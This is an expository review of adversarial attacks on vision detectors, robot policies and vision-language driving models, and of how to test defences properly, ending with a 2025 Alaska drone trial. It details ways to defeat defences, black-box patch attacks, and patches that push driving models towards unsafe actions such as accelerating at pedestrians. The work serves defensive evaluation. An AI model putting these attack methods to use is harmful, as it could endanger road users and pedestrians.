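Suppose a detector's confidence that it sees a pedestrian depends on the strength $x$ of a printed pattern, from 0 to 1:

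$$s(x) = 0.9 - 0.5x.$$

The detector reports the pedestrian if the confidence is at least 0.5, so any pattern strength $x$ above 0.8 hides them. The slope of the confidence is −0.5 everywhere, so attack software that starts at $x=0$ will keep raising $x$ until it succeeds. The developer then adds a step that rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth. The confidence now changes in jumps and is flat in between, so the software finds a slope of zero and never leaves $x=0$. The test records a failed attack, but a pattern of strength 0.9 still lowers the confidence to 0.45 and hides the pedestrian. An attacker could find it by trying all eleven rounded values, or by leaving out the rounding when calculating the slope.

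Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned that last trick into a general method. They used it and two related methods to attack nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The original papers claimed that all nine could withstand an opponent with full knowledge. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits on pixel changes set in those papers. Some of the defences changed each image at random, which makes any single slope misleading, so the attackers averaged the slopes over many random draws. Another defence trained the model on attacked images and did not mask gradients. Under attack, that model still classified 47% of small test pictures correctly.

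Defensive distillation, an older defence, shows how impressive a masked result can look. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to under 0.5% and shrank the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$. A computer can easily round such small gradients to zero, so the attack may have failed because it had no usable gradient, even if images that fool the network still existed.

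Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then examined thirteen recent defences and got past every one, usually reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake had been to reuse an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so the strength of a claim that a defence "withstood adaptive attacks" depends on how much effort the testers put into the attacks.

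### Eleven patch defences compared

These studies dealt with classifiers. For detectors, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on the detection of people. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, which they pasted into photographs to produce 94,000 test images. The table shows average precision for people under hiding attacks, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for the nine defences without a mathematical guarantee. With no defence, the average was 30.7.

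| Defence | How it works | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | finds the patch's outline | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | detects the patch | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | smooths abrupt changes | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | detects the patch | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | finds the patch's outline | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | looks for unusually irregular areas | 58.9 | 19.0 |
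| Zmask | looks for overactive parts of the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | generative model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The top three defences differ by less than a point in mean score, but their minimums range from 41 to 56. NutNet leads DIFFender by 20 points on the mean and by 44 on the minimum. The minimum is the better guide to how a defence will perform against an attacker who can choose the patch.

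The minimum covers every detector as well as every attack, though, and in eight of the nine rows it comes from Deformable DETR, which scored only 4.6 without a defence. For a team that uses YOLOv3, the relevant minimums are the ones for that detector, which were 48.7 with DIFFender and 81.2 with NutNet. Two of the defences lowered YOLOv7's average score under attack, from 65.1 with no defence to 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender.

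Zheng and colleagues also measured how accurately each defence located the patch, because some developers had reported only that measure. NAPGuard was by far the most accurate. NutNet was only average at locating patches, but attacks succeeded least often against it.

Locating a patch and removing its effect are different tasks. A defence that paints over the entire patch and an equal area of background removes the patch but has an IoU of only 0.5, while one that paints over four-fifths of the patch and nothing else has an IoU of 0.8 but leaves a fifth of the pattern in place. It also matters what else the defence paints over. In 540 photographs of printed patches, PAD tended to mistake people for patches, and many of the other defences overtook it.

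Most of the defences did little against natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs. SAC, for example, changed average precision by −0.01 points for one kind and +0.19 for another. But there was less to recover, because these patches did much less damage. Average precision with no defence was still 73.5 and 71.2.

Retraining defences on the new images raised their scores by 15 points on average. Against AdvCloak, a type of patch left out of the training images, SAC's score rose from 4.2 to 71.3, but Adyolo's rose only from 18.3 to 22.4. An opponent could compute a new patch after the retraining, and these figures don't show how well either defence would handle it.

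### Which defences survived adaptive attacks

When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks for individual defences, the ranking changed. SAC was easy to bypass. LGS, which detects abrupt changes between pixels, failed against patches computed to be smooth. NutNet, the best defence against ready-made patches, was more vulnerable than DIFFender, which had been one of the worst. PAD was largely unaffected, and Zmask and Jedi were also relatively resistant.

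PAD relies on a large, complicated model, which makes useful gradients hard to calculate. DIFFender uses a random process that makes its gradients unreliable. Athalye and colleagues found the same kinds of obstacle in defences that later failed. PAD and DIFFender may be robust, but a gradient-based attack hampered in this way cannot establish that. Averaging over DIFFender's randomness, or attacking PAD without gradients, would be more informative.

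The explanation for Zmask and Jedi is better. They detect properties that a patch seems to need to work, so a patch computed to avoid them also loses much of its effect on the detector. But both defences let many ordinary patches through, with minimums of 6.4 for Zmask and 19.0 for Jedi. An opponent facing Zmask has little need for an adaptive attack because a ready-made patch already works.

### How a badly tuned attack misleads

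An attack can also fail because nobody adjusted its settings properly. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated robot arms that act on camera images. In one task, the robot moved a can into a bin 98.5% of the time with no attack. Jiang then took a patch that other researchers had published to disrupt this kind of robot and recomputed it with larger steps, so that each pixel changed more at each stage of the calculation.

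The table shows the success rate over 200 trials for the policy (the model that controls the arm) with and without a defence. The defence retrains the policy's image-processing part to ignore the published patch. The last column is the share of the lost performance that the defence restored.

| Patch | Undefended | Defended | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 17.5% | 53.5% | 44% |
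| Recomputed, published step size | 18.5% | 54.0% | 44% |
| Step size × 5 | 3.0% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Step size × 15 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7% |
| Step size × 50 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 7% |

The released patch already looked strong, leaving the undefended policy with a success rate of 17.5%, but changing the step size lowered that to 2.5%. The effect on the defence was larger. A tester who used only the released patch would conclude that the defence raises success by 36 percentage points, when it adds only 7 against the best-tuned attack. On a second task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, the share recovered fell from 60% to 26%.

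Jiang checked for gradient masking and did not find it. The gradient kept roughly the same direction but shrank to between a tenth and a fifth of its size, because retraining had made the policy less sensitive to the patch. The defence still failed against a stronger attack, so ruling out gradient masking is not enough to show that a defence works. Jiang argues that the attack succeeded because it uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it takes full-sized steps however small the gradient is. This can't fully explain the failure, because the same sign-based attack with the published step size left the defence's share at 44%.

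Tuning an attack also means finding out when more computation stops helping. A different attack on the can task altered some of the camera images. The undefended policy succeeded 78% of the time when the attack used 50 rounds of calculation per image, 56% with 200 rounds and 64% with 500. The rise from 56% to 64% is probably noise, since repeating one 50-trial test with the same starting conditions changed the result by 8 points. Jiang settled on 200 rounds; stopping at 50 would have overstated the policy's success rate under this attack by 22 points.

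### Are vision-language models inherently robust?

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, trained six of them to recognise traffic signs, choose a steering direction and detect vehicles. Under attack, conventional networks lost 33% to 74% of their performance on these tasks, while the vision-language models lost less than 8% on average. The researchers concluded that such models are inherently more robust, even without any training on attacked images. (Their detailed results give a slightly larger average loss of 8.7 percentage points for models trained on one task each, and 12.7 points on traffic signs.)

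The three attacks were shadows cast on signs, a dirty-looking patch on the road and a camouflage pattern for cars. All came from earlier work on conventional networks. The camouflage, for instance, was designed to deceive detectors such as YOLOv3. The study calls the attacks "unseen" because no model had trained on them, but it doesn't report any attack computed against the vision-language models. It therefore compares conventional networks with vision-language models using attacks designed for the conventional kind.

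Attacks made for one model can make almost any different design look strong. *The Unseen Adversaries* includes a test of image classifiers with patches computed on three older convolutional networks. The patches succeeded 26% to 58% of the time against those three networks, but only about 0.7% of the time against two transformers. This shows that those patches rarely work on the two transformers, but the test included no patches made for the transformers.

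Several of the same researchers later attacked vision-language models directly in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026). They used the CARLA simulator to test three models that recommend driving actions. They put a patch on a bus shelter or billboard, asked the model what the car should do, and adjusted the patch to bring the answer closer to an unsafe one, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian. Each patch took 150 rounds of adjustment and about 6,000 queries, without access to the model's inner workings. The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the attack, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it.

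This doesn't directly refute the 2025 result, because the models and tasks differ. But one of the three systems, LeapVAD, interprets the scene with Qwen-VL, which was also among the six models in the earlier study. LeapVAD gave the unsafe answer in 75% of frames, which makes the word "inherently" hard to defend. Settling the matter would require computing shadows, road patches and camouflage against the six original models. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving (2025)* already describes a way to compute camouflage for models of this general kind.

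### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on certain images. The proof covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, so knowing how the defence works does not help an opponent break this guarantee.

One common method uses masks. The software covers a different part of the image each time, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide, the patch is at most 32 and each mask is 64. One mask covers a patch at any of 33 starting positions, and there are 193 possible starting positions in each direction, so the number of masks needed per direction is

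$$\left\lceil \frac{224-32+1}{64-32+1} \right\rceil = \left\lceil \frac{193}{33} \right\rceil = 6,$$

or 36 masks for the whole image.

Let $x$ be a clean image with the correct label $y$, and suppose the model $f$ gives the right answer on all 36 masked versions of it. An attacker adds a patch, producing $x'$. Some mask $m_j$ hides the patch completely, so the masked image is the same as it would have been without the attack:

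$$m_j(x') = m_j(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(m_j(x')) = y.$$

If the patch makes the model give a wrong answer for the full image, that answer disagrees with the answer for mask $j$, and the software raises an alarm whatever the pattern on the patch.

The guarantee covers only images that pass the check. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods could not certify an image if the model misclassified it or gave inconsistent answers for its masked versions, and extends certification to such images. The share of images that a defence can certify is also measured on a test set, so it may be lower in fog or at night. Even when a defence raises an alarm, it has not necessarily detected the object correctly, and an opponent who wants to stop a car or exhaust a guard may be content to set off alarms.

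The limits assumed for the attack matter just as much. If the patch is 50 pixels wide instead of 32, the 36 masks may no longer cover it and the proof does not apply. *CertMask (2025)*, which reduces the number of masks needed, leaves patches of unknown size to future work. Larger patches are also harder to certify against. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models (2025)*, earlier methods based on voting could not certify any image from the ImageNet collection against patches 96 pixels wide. More patches require more computation, because the software has to try combinations of masks. There are 630 ways to choose two of the 36 masks and 7,140 ways to choose three.

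Zheng and colleagues included two certified defences for detectors in their benchmark. Against a single patch from one known attack, YOLOv3 scored 68.5 and 69.2 with these defences, compared with 87.4 with NutNet and 32.2 with no defence. NutNet's score could fall against an attack designed for it. The certified defences' scores are not guaranteed minimums either, because they also come from tests against one attack and can include images for which there is no proof. To compare the defences fairly, a tester needs the certified share for the certified defences and the result of a serious adaptive attack on NutNet.

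Some guarantees depend on how many inputs are corrupted rather than on the size of a patch. The robots in the study by Jiang plan several steps ahead, so seven or eight overlapping predictions usually cover each movement, and standard software averages them. If seven predictions are 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 90, the average is 22 but the median is 11. As long as fewer than half the predictions are corrupted, the median stays within the range of the clean ones. In 53,704 moments that met this condition, the median never left that range, while the average left it 81% to 93% of the time. When three out of every seven camera readings were attacked, switching to the median raised the success rate on the can task from 33.5% to 67.5%.

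A patch fixed in the scene breaks the assumption because it affects every prediction similarly. Under the released patch, the robot succeeded 19% of the time with either method. Software that looks for disagreement between predictions has the same weakness. Although the patch cut the robot's success rate to 4%, one of two such monitors never raised an alarm, and the other raised one in 2% of trials.

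### The order of an adaptive test

The tester starts by giving the attacking team full details of the defence, including its code, trained values and thresholds. If the defence uses randomness, the team should know how the randomness is generated but not the random numbers used in a particular run. The attack should target the whole system, including any step that cleans up the image. It should aim both to evade the defence and to fool the detector, because an attack that only makes the patch harder to find may produce one that the defence misses but that has no effect on the detector.

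Next, the team tunes the attack by varying the step size, the number of rounds and the starting pattern until further changes no longer improve it, first on the undefended detector and then on the defended one. The team tries simple attacks first because it is easier to work out why they fail.

The team then raises the attack's budget until the system fails, either by allowing larger pixel changes or by enlarging a patch until it covers the target. With no limit, any attack should reach 100% success, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a faulty attack, such as a larger budget that doesn't increase success, or a single-step attack that beats one with many steps. Extreme budgets are for checking the attack, and the main result should still come from a budget that the opponent could have.

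After that, the team tries attacks that don't use gradients. If these do better than attacks with full access, the defence is probably masking its gradients. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, which uses only a detector's reported confidence scores to choose the patch's position, pattern and size. It hid the detector's highest-confidence object in 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with the transformer-based YOLOS. Its success rate on YOLOv5 rose from under half with patches up to 80 pixels wide to about two-thirds at 160, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the patch size.

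Finally, the tester reports the worst result, which depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose one patch hides the target in 40 of 100 scenes and another hides it in 30, including 10 of the same scenes. An attacker who can choose the patch after seeing the scene succeeds in 60 scenes, while one who has to print a single patch in advance succeeds in 40. The tester should also report the defended system's speed and its accuracy without an attack. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

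### The objection that full knowledge is unrealistic

Few opponents will have the source code of a car's detector, let alone its trained values. A manufacturer might reasonably object that a test that gives the attacker all of this measures a danger that will never arise, and could lead it to reject a defence that would stop nearly every real attacker. Earlier results give this objection some support, since several transfer attacks, which were computed on other models, had little effect on DINO.

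But an opponent may need much less than full knowledge. The attack on confidence scores works without access to the detector's internals, although it needs many queries. (The results give a median of 1,079 per image for YOLOv5, but another passage in the paper gives 49.) The opponent also doesn't always need to know which model is in use. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested patches made for one driving model on two others in simulation. The patches kept 73% to 91% of the success they had on their original target. Transfer was stronger between models with similar image-processing parts, so dissimilar models might share fewer weaknesses.

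Secrets also tend to leak over the life of a product. An employee may leave, or a researcher may buy the car and take it apart. A defence that works only while its design is secret could then fail in every vehicle at once, and the manufacturer would have no earlier test results for how badly it would fail.

It makes sense to run both tests and report them separately. The result with full disclosure shows how much protection would remain if attackers learned the design, and the result under the expected threat model shows how much there is today. If a defence lets through 5% of attacks under the expected threat model and 90% with full disclosure, most of its protection comes from secrecy. The manufacturer can still use it, but has to keep the design secret and plan for replacing the defence. The real rate with full disclosure may be higher than 90%, because a more skilful team could find a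 better attack.

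## From a missed detection to a system failure

An attack that beats a detector and its defence changes only the list of bounding boxes the detector outputs. A car runs a stop sign only if the rest of its software, and possibly its driver, fails to make up for that change. Later stages of the software can also preserve a false box or turn a small error into a large one.

### Between the detector and the brakes

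The first of these stages is usually a tracker, which links the boxes from successive frames and predicts where each object will be next. It ignores a new object until the detector reports it several times in a row, and keeps a known object for a while after the detector loses it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the settings for two open-source driving systems. Apollo starts a track after four consecutive detections and deletes it after six consecutive misses, while Autoware uses three and five. A third setting from a research paper tolerates 40 misses. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 56 km/h covers 9 metres during six misses and 62 metres during 40.

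Some systems store stationary objects, such as signs, for longer than moving ones. Other sensors may detect an object that the camera missed, although LiDAR can't read a speed limit. The planner then decides whether the object matters, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. A human driver who is watching the road can brake for a stop sign that the software missed. Neither that driver nor the one behind can do as much about sudden braking for a sign that isn't there.

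An attack can fail at any of these stages, but in the Autoware test none of the software stopped the LiDAR attack, and the vehicle hit the mock car.

### Thirty combinations on commercial cars

At the 2025 NDSS security conference, researchers led by Ningfei Wang presented tests of published traffic sign attacks on four commercial vehicle models. Of the 30 combinations they tried, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

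Two out of thirty is 6.67%, so the remaining two combinations must have worked every time. This fits the researchers' finding that existing attacks can be 100% successful against certain functions of commercial systems. The average doesn't describe any of the cars, because the attack success rate is 100% for a car with one of the vulnerable functions, while the other combinations never worked.

The 28 failures may be partly due to poor transfer, since the attacks were designed for academic models. The researchers identified another potential major cause, which they call spatial memorisation. Once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps that sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, even if the detector no longer detects it. They inferred this from the cars' behaviour, because manufacturers don't publish the software. The 28 failures alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

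Spatial memory also affects how tests must be run. If a sign from the previous run is still in the car's memory, the car may report it whether or not the attack works. For a later test on commercial cars, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports driving the car away from the site after each trial and making sure its memory had cleared before the next.

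### Every moment or just one

Suppose the camera has $N$ chances to recognise a sign during one approach, and the car remembers any sign it recognises. A hiding attack then has to succeed at every one of those moments, while an appearing attack only has to succeed once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the success rates per approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^N, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

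If an approach has 20 moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign throughout only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of approaches. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment produces a false sign at least once in $1-0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$ of them. To succeed in 90% of approaches, a hiding attack would need a success rate of 99.5% per moment, while an appearing attack would need only 11%.

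The moments in an approach, like video frames in a track test, are probably not independent. If all 20 succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work in 90% of approaches and the appearing attack in 10%. The true figures probably lie between these and the figures for independent moments, so correlation makes it easier to keep a sign hidden and harder to fake one. Suppose the hiding attack works at every moment on cloudy days and at 80% of moments on sunny ones, and half of the approaches are on cloudy days. The average per moment is still 90%, but the sign stays hidden in about 51% of approaches instead of 12%. If an appearing attack never works on cloudy days and works at 20% of moments on sunny ones, the share of approaches in which it works at least once falls from 88% to about 49%.

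Differences within an approach have the opposite effect. If a hiding attack always works at 18 of the 20 moments and always fails at the other two, it also averages 90%, but it never hides the sign from a car with spatial memory. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch on it. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 metres away. It hid the sign in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres, in all frames from 8 to 4 metres, and in 46% over the last few metres. A car with spatial memory would probably have stored the sign before the patch began to work.

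The researchers who tested the commercial cars also developed success measures that model this memory and applied them to earlier attacks. The success rates of hiding attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% under the older measures to at most 6.6% under the new ones. The similarity to the 6.67% from the road tests is a coincidence. The new rates are calculated from a model of the memory, so they apply only to cars that have such a memory and use it as the researchers assumed.

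Requiring several detections before the car reacts helps keep out false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the car begins to stop only after detecting the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Under a simpler rule that requires three detections out of 20 independent moments, the 90% hiding attack succeeds in 68% of approaches, up from 12% when one detection is enough. The 10% appearing attack succeeds in 32%, down from 88%.

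### Where on the approach the attack works

Two years before the tests on commercial cars, Wang and colleagues measured how often published patches would make a simulated car run a stop sign. They printed the signs at full size and filmed them from the position of a passing car, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. For each stretch of road, they counted how often a detector missed the sign. In the simulator, they deleted the same share of detections at random and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard controller.

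None of the five pairings of attack and detector caused a violation at 40, 48 or 56 km/h, with ten runs at each speed. The most successful patch, from an attack called RP2, had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector YOLOv2. But YOLOv2 never found even an unpatched sign more than 20 metres away. Its average miss rate on the unpatched sign over the same distances was 66%, so the patch added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the patched sign slightly more often than the unpatched one.

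The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the part of the approach between the point where the detector can first recognise the sign and the braking distance, after which a detection comes too late for the car to stop. They also changed the mix of sign sizes used to compute the patch. Earlier attacks had used all sizes equally often, but at constant speed, the number of frames in which a sign appears $s$ pixels wide is proportional to $1/s^2$, because the sign's apparent size grows slowly in the distance and quickly near the car.

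The table compares the original and redesigned attacks. The researchers left out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for a clean sign.

| Attack and detector | Success, whole approach | Success, critical part | Violations, 40 km/h | Violations, 48 km/h | Violations, 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% | – | – |
| RP2 on YOLOv2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
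| FTE on YOLOv3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

An attack with an overall success rate of 71.2% caused no violations, while one with a rate of 62.3% caused a violation in every run at 56 km/h. Success in the critical part of the approach predicts violations better, but it doesn't determine them. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had a violation rate between 10% and 100%, depending on speed, though the 10% comes from a version with an extra smoothing term.

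Whether an attack causes a violation depends on how hard the car brakes as well as on the patch. At 56 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 20 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 3.4 needs 36. The original FTE attack caused no violations with the harder braking under any of the three tracker settings tested, but it caused violations in up to half of the runs with the gentler braking. The gently braking car had to recognise the sign from farther away, where the same patch worked much better.

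Deleting detections at random treats the frames as independent, but misses tend to come in runs, which makes the tracker more likely to drop a sign. Detections come in runs too, which makes it easier to start a track, so random deletion could make the tracker look better or worse than it is. Replaying the detector's output from the filmed approaches would avoid the problem.

The result for stop signs doesn't hold for pedestrians. In the same simulator, the car hit a pedestrian wearing a published T-shirt pattern in 47% of runs on average, and one wearing the redesigned version in 82%. With YOLOv5, the published pattern led to no collisions at 40 km/h but to collisions in 60% of runs at 56 km/h. There are no matching collision rates for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the patterns may not have caused all of these collisions.

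Wu and colleagues found a similar effect of speed. Their simulated car stopped safely for a clean sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With an adversarial patch on the sign, it missed more stops the faster it drove, because fewer frames contained the sign. At 40 km/h it missed over half of them, even when the researchers had weakened the patch by partly matching its brightness to the surroundings. In one version of their defence, if a tracked sign suddenly disappears, the software runs a group of randomly varied detectors to look for it again. This prevented every missed stop up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h the car still missed a stop in rare cases, because the tracker sometimes had too little time to register the sign before the patch hid it.

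### Memory and false signs

Spatial memory protects a detection system against attacks that hide a real sign, but it also preserves false detections. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack* describes DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to make pictures that detectors mistake for traffic signs. In a survey, only 21% of people thought its pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual stop sign. Outdoors at night, the detector reported a stop sign in only 47.8% of frames. The researchers put the attack's success rate against a system with spatial memory at 100%, because the system has to detect the false sign only once to remember it.

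False speed limit and children-crossing signs had a 97% success rate on two commercial vehicles, where success meant that an observer in the back seat saw the sign appear on the car's display. This is strong evidence that the car's recognition system registered the false sign, but it doesn't show that the car would have slowed down.

The same researchers therefore simulated complete drives and counted unnecessary stops. The car stopped in all ten runs with the DiffSign picture and in none with three older designs. One of the older designs had fooled eight detectors in an average of 46% of test images. By the formula above, that rate should be more than enough over 20 moments. The researchers attribute the design's failure to its range. In their outdoor comparison, another of the older designs worked only from about 15 metres, while DiffSign worked from 30. An appearing attack may need to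 succeed only once, but it must do so early enough for the car to react.

The commercial results suggest that spatial memory makes a car safer against hiding attacks that work only part of the time, which includes most of those in the literature, but also lets one false detection affect the car until it passes the spot. The multi-frame detectors in *ATLAS* had a similar weakness, since they accepted more phantom vehicles than the single-frame ones. A manufacturer that tested only hiding attacks would see the benefit of a longer memory but miss the increased vulnerability to false detections.

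The protection also depends on the car having already recognised the sign. *SoK* (2022), an earlier simulation study, found that patches effective at close range failed because the car had already started tracking the sign. If a patch works from the greatest distance at which the detector can see the sign, the car has no earlier detection to rely on.

### When later stages correct or amplify an error

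Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three complete driving programs from a public competition in the CARLA simulator. The programs turn camera images directly into a path or control commands, without a separate list of detected objects. Patches on the road made all three stop the car. In further tests on one program, TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor a patch that had not been adjusted for the simulator's lighting stopped the car.

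Patches meant to steer the car out of its lane failed, even though they changed the model's predicted direction. When the predicted path points too far from the next GPS waypoint, TCP and another program, NEAT, ignore the prediction and steer towards the waypoint. With this rule switched off, the attack on TCP succeeded, but NEAT still followed the road, probably because its controller smooths steering commands.

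A test of the model alone would have counted these steering attacks as successes. But the patches were computed without knowledge of the rules, and an attacker who knew the limit might keep each deviation just inside it. A rule about direction also does not prevent an unnecessary stop.

Later stages can amplify errors as well. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examines an attack in which one of several cars sharing sensor data sends false data to the others. The attacker shifts the reported position of a real vehicle by at most half a metre per frame, over three frames. This produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which led to an error of 3 to 5 metres in the vehicle's predicted path. In closed-loop simulation, attacks that made a vehicle seem to move out of the attacked car's way increased the risk of a collision and caused some collisions. A box that is off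 by half a metre could still count as correct on the nuScenes detection benchmark.

An attack's success rate against a planner is no better a measure of harm than its success rate against a detector. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch had a 100% success rate against four planners on one recorded drive. The collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of them and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. A random pattern also had a 100% success rate against one planner, but that planner's collision rate didn't change. All of these collision rates are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that each increase may come from only two scenes.

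### Can detector scores predict collisions?

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, directly compared detector scores with simulated collisions. They ran 100 simulations with each of 12 camera-based detectors. In each simulation, a car with automatic emergency braking drove to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path. They then calculated how closely each score correlated with the collision rate.

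| Score | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Coverage score (mAUSC) | 0.814 |
| Average of NDS and coverage score | 0.925 |

The coverage score measures whether a predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car, without placing the object farther away than it is. IoU penalises a box 80 centimetres too close and one 80 centimetres too far away equally, although the car may brake early in the first case and late in the second.

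Based on the squared correlations, mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates, and the best combination of scores accounts for 86%. These figures may not hold for other detectors or emergencies, because 11 of the 12 detectors were versions of PGD and all 12 faced the same kind of emergency. The simulations also included no attacks. An attack on one object barely changes mAP, so mAP wouldn't measure security even if it correlated perfectly with collision rates among detectors that weren't under attack.

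*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with more weight on the near side of objects cut the collision rate of a complete driving model by nearly 30%. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes weighting each detection error by the effort the car would need to avoid the resulting collision.

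How well a planner's score predicts its driving also depends on what the score measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between driving performance in simulation and the usual error score, which is the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. A score that checks the planned path for problems such as collisions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance across eight planners, but the planner ranked third on that score came fifth in the driving test.

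One difficulty with closed-loop tests is defining failure. *RACF* (2026), which tests stop sign attacks on a real vehicle, counts late braking as a failure even if the vehicle eventually stops. The attack always succeeded when the patch covered 90% or more of the sign, but a plain sheet of cardboard might have worked as well, since it would have hidden just as much of the sign.

The total number of incidents can also mislead, because an attack may replace one kind of incident with another. *ReasonBreak* (2026) describes cases in which an attack seemed to reduce some incidents, since a car that has already left its path may never reach the place where it would otherwise have failed. Some of the driving models left the road so often without an attack that the researchers could hardly measure the attack's effect on road departures.

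Collisions are also rare, so comparing systems by collision count takes many runs. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested several ways of running a detector, each over 465 simulated drives. The best had 2 preventable collisions and the worst had 8. If those two were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. The study therefore also counted missed necessary stops and unnecessary hard braking. The method with 2 collisions had significantly less unnecessary hard braking than every other method that used a detector, and it missed significantly fewer necessary stops than two of them.

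## Field trials with a live opponent

In the simulated drives and the road tests on commercial cars, researchers chose the attack before the vehicle set off. In a field trial, a live opponent with real equipment can switch methods or wait for a better moment. The opponent's equipment can also perform unexpectedly. One of the main findings of a 2025 trial of attack drones in Alaska was that the jammers hardly worked.

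### The Alaska drone trial

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, held the trial over four days in late June 2025 on an army range near Fairbanks. Five companies brought drones or radios. Most were flying their systems outside a laboratory for the first time, according to Defense News.

AeroVironment and Dragoon brought prototype long-range drones that must navigate without satellite signals, recognise a target on the ground and crash into it. According to Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025), two Ukrainian manufacturers in the same project, Artemis, were flying theirs in Ukraine instead.

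Soldiers from the Army's 11th Airborne Division played the opponent. In *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any*, Stockman describes six jammers on a mountaintop that were supposed to overpower the signals from the drones' operators. Both these jammers and the newer equipment that some soldiers carried in backpacks had hardly any effect. Much of the division's equipment was more than 20 years old and came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The soldiers did better once the trial shifted towards jamming satellite navigation, which suited the equipment. By the fourth day they were using the equipment more effectively.

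AeroVironment's drone at first failed to launch. It then flew long distances and hit a target using GPS, but it never hit one after the soldiers had blocked GPS. One drone crashed into a hillside close to the soldiers with the jammers. Dragoon had engine trouble and then navigation problems, and one of its drones flew past the target and caught fire. On the last day, a Dragoon drone recognised an armoured personnel carrier and hit it. This was the wrong vehicle, but the organisers counted the hit as a success.

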